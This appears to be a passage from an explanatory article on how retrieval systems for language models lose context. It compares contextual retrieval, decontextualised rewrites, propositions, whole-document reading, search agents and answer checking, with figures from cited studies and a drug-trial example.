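Law firms and companies often write documents from templates, so two contracts or annual reports may differ only in a name, a year and a few figures. If a system asked about ACME retrieves the sentence about 3% growth from another company's filing, the model can repeat it accurately and still give the wrong answer.

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* tests search on a collection with increasing numbers of similar documents. Results got worse faster with ordinary embeddings than with InSeNT-trained embeddings, which could use the rest of each document to tell similar chunks apart.

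The results were less encouraging on one of ConTEB's adapted datasets, a set of 36 questions about companies' environmental and social reports. Ordinary embeddings scored 36.8, contextual retrieval 34.8, and late chunking without extra training 31.7. InSeNT scored 43.1. With so few questions, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that adding context reliably solves the problem.

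A simpler precaution is to store the company's name and the year with each chunk and have the software filter on them before it searches. This works only if the user supplies those details or the software can work them out from the question.

### Are the final answers more accurate?

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that better retrieval "directly translates to better performance" in later tasks. However, its *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* reports only recall and nDCG, which measure retrieval. The appendix's sample questions come with reference answers, so Anthropic could have tested the final answers too. ConTEB, CRAwLeR, and the studies by Zhou and colleagues and Kuehlkamp and colleagues also measure only retrieval.

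Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, evaluated answers as well as retrieval. They first compared the methods' retrieval on about 300 documents and 50 questions from a medical collection. On nDCG for the top five results, ordinary chunks scored 0.303 with their best embedding model, late chunking scored 0.309, and contextual retrieval with keyword search and reranking scored 0.317. These differences are very small for a test of 50 questions.

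To test the answers, Merola and Singh used questions from MS MARCO, a collection based on web searches, and a compressed version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model received the notes along with the chunks, so the notes had a fair chance to improve its reading of the text. They judged the differences in scores too small to be significant.

This is weak evidence that the notes are useless. MS MARCO supplied short passages without the full documents they came from, so the model writing the notes could restore almost none of the missing context. The same small model also wrote the notes, and CRAwLeR's results suggest that the choice of model for that job matters a lot.

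None of these studies shows that contextual retrieval or late chunking reduces misstatements in final answers. To find out, researchers would need to ask systems the same questions with and without the added context and check the answers against the whole documents. They would also need to test the notes both in the index alone and in the prompt, because notes that are only in the index can help the model only by improving which passages the search returns.

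## What should the model read: the passage, a rewritten passage or the whole document?

Contextual notes and late chunking mainly help a search find the right passage. Developers can also change what the model reads by rewriting a passage so that it makes sense alone, breaking the document into single facts, adding the surrounding text, or supplying the whole document. With any of these methods, they can then check the finished answer against the source.

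### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki et al., 2021) sets two conditions for a valid rewrite. A reader must be able to understand the new sentence without any other text, and it must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence, read in its document. In the paper's main example, a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the football World Cup includes the sentence "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

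A sentence can imply more than its truth conditions. When somebody asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, answering with the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it hasn't. Choi and colleagues deliberately leave such implications out of their definition. They also define context as the sentences that come before the one to be rewritten. A rewrite can therefore meet both conditions even if a later section withdraws the finding or makes an exception to it.

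Researchers paid people to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they could stand alone, which took about four minutes per sentence. Of the 11,290 sentences in the training set, the annotators edited 60%, left 31% unchanged, and judged that small edits couldn't make the other 9% stand alone (12% in the evaluation set). The annotators often disagreed about which sentences couldn't be fixed this way (a kappa of 0.30). The researchers reviewed 100 of the human rewrites and found the content acceptable in 89.

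Software did somewhat worse than people: *Get the Gist?* (Kane and Schubert, 2023) judged 74.5% of GPT-3.5's rewrites valid, against 87.5% of human ones. Most of the failures left a pronoun or a vague noun unexplained. Current models would presumably do better on the same sentences. But Wikipedia is easy material because its writers assume readers know little about the subject, and Choi and colleagues found news and fiction much harder in a pilot.

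Snippets from scientific papers are also harder to rewrite than Wikipedia sentences. *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the title, section heading and surrounding paragraph give enough context to rewrite 80–90% of Wikipedia sentences, but only 20% of snippets from papers on language technology. Adding the abstract raised the figure for papers to 50%. Computer scientists needed about five minutes per scientific snippet and a minute and a half per Wikipedia sentence.

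Newman and colleagues also require the software to put any words it adds in square brackets, so that readers can see them. Their system, built on OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, got the brackets wrong in 24% of its rewrites. In 45%, something relevant was still missing or the rewrite raised a new question. Rewrites by people had the latter problem 34% of the time.

How much context should a rewrite add? Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, considered this for fact-checking. Their rule is to remove every ambiguity and then choose the wording that the most documents would support:

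best rewrite = the m in M with the largest |E(m)|

Among unambiguous rewrites, the better one is fully supported by more documents. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth, because many articles about Jansson won't mention the date. Depending on the prompt, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites added so much that a checker could reject a true claim over an added detail.

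The rule is sensible for names but risky for caveats. The rewrite should include an age limit if it is part of what the claim means. Software that treats the limit as just a detail about the study may follow the rule and leave it out.

A rewrite can itself misstate the source. It may fill a gap with the wrong name, as Robert Kofahl did when he added "[fossil hominids]" to the *New Scientist* quotation. It may also delete a word such as "but" or "therefore", which Choi and colleagues allow when the word makes no sense out of context. That word is often the only sign that something is missing. Deleting "But" from "But they do leave their trash", for example, removes the reader's reason to wonder what came before.

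Automatic safeguards can miss an edit that changes a claim. Kane and Schubert's software compares the original sentence with the words outside the brackets in the edited one, and accepts the edit if at least half of all the distinct words in the two appear in both. An edit that dropped "not" from a sentence of ten different words would pass, because the other nine words would still match.

### Breaking a document into single facts

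In *Dense X Retrieval*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to all of English Wikipedia. They split it into propositions, short statements of one fact each. Each proposition must be impossible to split further and make sense alone, and together they must carry the meaning of the text. For example, a passage about the Leaning Tower of Pisa becomes three propositions: the tower's angle before restoration, its angle now, and how far its top is displaced. This turned 41 million passages into 257 million propositions averaging 11 words.

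This clearly helped with finding facts. With Contriever, a search model trained without labelled questions, the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages rose from 43.0% to 52.7%. With GTR, which was trained on labelled questions, it rose from 65.2% to 68.0%. The gains were largest for obscure subjects. Propositions also fit more facts into a prompt, since ten of them are about as long as two passages. When LLaMA-2-7B answered from 500 tokens of text, the share of answers it got exactly right was 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher with propositions than with passages.

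In a sample of 445 propositions, the original passage didn't fully support six (1.3%), and another 14 couldn't be understood on their own. If that sample is typical, the full collection contains more than three million propositions that their Wikipedia passages don't fully support.

Exceptions are a bigger problem, because this method separates them from their rules by design. The credit card's $15 minimum payment and its exception for small balances would be two propositions. All the propositions together may preserve the agreement's meaning, but a search returns only a few of them.

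Arguments are damaged in the same way, because words like "although" and "unless" connect one proposition to another. The tests by Chen and colleagues wouldn't show this damage, since their questions had short factual answers.

*Disco-RAG* (2026) describes a possible fix. A language model labels any rhetorical relation between each ordered pair of retrieved chunks, which means checking 90 pairs for ten chunks. The labels could show the answering model that one chunk limits another, but only if both were retrieved.

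### Searching small and supplying more

A system can search with small units and then give the model the larger text around each match. Chen and colleagues also tested this, searching on propositions but passing the original passages to a model that extracts answers. When the model received five passages, searching on propositions instead of passages raised exact matches from 24.9% to 31.1% with Contriever and from 36.0% to 38.7% with GTR. So developers can get much of the benefit of propositions without making the model answer from isolated facts. The passages averaged only 58 words, though, so the test doesn't show how much surrounding text is enough.

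Restoring a document's title and abstract may also help. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about research papers, with each paper mixed in with ten others. The questions identified the right paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The models received three paragraphs alone, three paragraphs with their papers' titles and abstracts, or all 11 papers in full. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

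| Model | Bare paragraphs | With titles and abstracts | Whole papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.474 | 0.566 | 0.697 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.513 | 0.474 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.487 | 0.539 | 0.658 |

These scores cover only 38 questions, so one question is worth 0.026. The gain from titles and abstracts was one to four questions for four of the models, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse with them. The advantage of whole papers is more convincing because every model did best with them.

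Including the text around a passage doesn't help when an exception is far away, and a search for the exception may fail. Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval on news questions that needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten chunks included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. A question about a rule with a distant exception also needs facts from separate places, but the user may not know there is a second fact to look for.

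### Reading everything

If the documents fit into the prompt, the system can skip the search. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the manuals for three factory machines and 162 safety questions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, answered either from retrieved passages or from all three manuals at once.

| | Retrieved passages | All three manuals |
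|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| Average input | 8,399 tokens | 247,754 tokens |
| Average cost per question | 0.45 cents | 11.8 cents |
| Average time | 5.4 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Answers were clearly more accurate when the model read the full manuals instead of passages, but they cost 26 times as much. The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The full manuals weren't always better, since in 27 cases the passages led to a correct answer and the manuals didn't, compared with 52 cases of the reverse. Some of the apparent errors were reasonable refusals, because the reference answer relied on information that wasn't in the text.

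Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default and loading whole manuals when the system's confidence is low. This would save a lot of money, but confidence is unlikely to be low when a passage looks complete, even if it is missing context.

Models also make mistakes with long inputs. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, accuracy fell as the books got longer, whether the models read the whole text or searched it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained its performance when reading the whole text. Banerjee and colleagues planted two related facts in long texts and asked models to cite both. GPT-5 cited each fact more than 95% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 64.6% of the time and the supporting one 21.4%. The supporting fact was consistent with general knowledge, so Sonnet may not have needed it, but without that citation a reader would have seen only part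 of the evidence.

There is also evidence in favour of passages. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) gave a model the same amount of web text either as selected chunks or as whole pages. Chunks scored 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points higher at every limit from 256 to 6,144 tokens, because a page uses up the space on unrelated text. This doesn't contradict the results from the manuals and research papers, where the model had room for everything. Whole documents seem to help when they fit, and chunks make better use of a tight limit. (The quality decline at large context budgets, described earlier, is a further reason not to fill the prompt with loosely related text.)

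### Do agents open the page?

An agent can avoid reading every document in full by searching first and opening only those that look useful. When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading full documents, the model's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, with fewer than two full reads per question. Another model in the same test used the tool for roughly one question in four and gained little.

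Agents can do very well on long documents. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports 92% correct answers on company filings, close to the 94% the model scored when given the right evidence, but the agent used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) reports 3.3 times as many input tokens and answers that took 50% longer. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that explores files used 39 times as many tokens as a plain keyword search for a small gain, scoring 77.4 against 74.7.

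These figures describe agents that open pages, but many agents answer from search snippets. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the tasks where it searched the web. In one of these, it was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

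How often a model answers without opening a page depends heavily on the model and the search tool. When Walters and colleagues gave every model the same saved search results, gpt-oss-120b did this 2.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B 76% of the time. Luna's rate dropped to 9.9%, lower than with its ordinary web search, so the set-up of that search evidently made a large difference.

Across the models, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This difference could partly reflect which questions led a model to open pages, so a second test is more informative. Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page, but never when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's errors fell only from 16 to 8, so some models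 can read the right page and still give the old answer.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) found that agents often failed to open the page with the answer even when it was the top result. The study used about 25 questions that each model had previously got wrong. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with supplying a neutral passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

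Opening a page doesn't always mean reading all of it either. Pagadala and colleagues cut off each opened page after 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words, which would lose most of a long report. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), each search result included up to 10,000 characters of page text, so the agent had much more than a snippet without opening anything. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's AI search, which removes content it classifies as irrelevant before passing a document to the model. The removed text could include a caveat.

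Snippets are still useful for choosing what to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) tested agents that choose sections of a document using each section's heading and a 25-token snippet. Without the snippets, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points, presumably because a heading gives a section's topic but doesn't show whether the section answers the question.

### Checking the answer after the model has written it

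A system can also look for errors after generating an answer. It can check that each quotation appears word for word in the source and then test each claim against the text around the quotation or the full page.

The quotation check is quick, needs no language model, and would catch the invented quotations reported in the EBU study. But it can't detect context stripping, because an accurately copied quotation passes even when the omitted text would change how it reads, as with Darwin's sentence about the eye.

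The check does give the software the quotation's position, which it can use to fetch the heading above and the paragraphs on either side for the next test. If a rewrite has added words, the software can delete everything in square brackets before looking for a match, provided the brackets are in the right places.

Checking a claim against the wider text can catch a missing exception, but this depends on what the judge looks for. Walters and colleagues checked citations against saved copies of the full pages. A language model could approve an answer if it found supporting text, but only a person could fail one when the decision required judgement. This helps avoid false accusations and suits questions about football clubs. But when an answer leaves out a caveat, the source still contains a supporting sentence, so the model could approve the answer without considering the caveat in the next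 sentence.

The claims also need enough context for the test to work. Gunjal and Durrett checked claims from biographies against articles about several people with the same name. When the claims had no added context, the checker identified only 22.4% of the unsupported ones, since an article about the wrong person could appear to confirm them. Adding identifying details raised this to 38.8%, which is still poor. The checker was a small model, and a current model would probably do better.

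A full-page check takes roughly as much compute as giving the model the page to begin with, but the system only needs to check the pages the answer cites, which may be a small share of those it retrieved.

### Which methods would save the trial report?

The 70-year-old who asks about the drug's side effects needs to know about the heading "First month", the age limit in an earlier section, and the liver failures in a later one, but the retrieved passage includes none of them.

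| What the model reads | Heading | Age limit | Liver failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sentences | No | No | No |
| The sentences, rewritten | Yes | Only if the rewriter sees the earlier section | No |
| Propositions | Yes | Only if the search finds that proposition too | Only if the search finds that proposition too |
| The section around the sentences | Yes | No | No |
| That section and the ones on either side | Yes | Only if it is in the section just before | Only if they are in the section just after |
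| The whole report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A good rewrite would be "[In the first month of the trial, among people under 65,] no serious side effects were seen." This is much better, and the patient can see that the trial left out people of 70. But the rewrite meets both of Choi and colleagues' conditions without mentioning the liver failures, because those failures don't change whether the sentence about the first month is true.

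Propositions might do better than ordinary chunks here, because a short statement that three patients had liver failure could rank higher in a search for side effects than a long chunk that mentions it in passing. But it would still compete with the proposition that repeats the patient's own words, and the age limit would be a separate proposition that barely resembles the question.

If an agent opens the report and reads past the first month, it has the same chance as a model given the whole text. But the reassuring snippet gives it little reason to do either.

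The result of a check after writing would depend on how the answer was worded. The quotation check would pass both sentences, and a test against the whole report could still accept an answer limited to the first month. To catch that answer, the judge would need an instruction closer to the rule of completeness, telling it to identify what else in the report the patient should read with the quotation. None of the studies in this section tested such an instruction.
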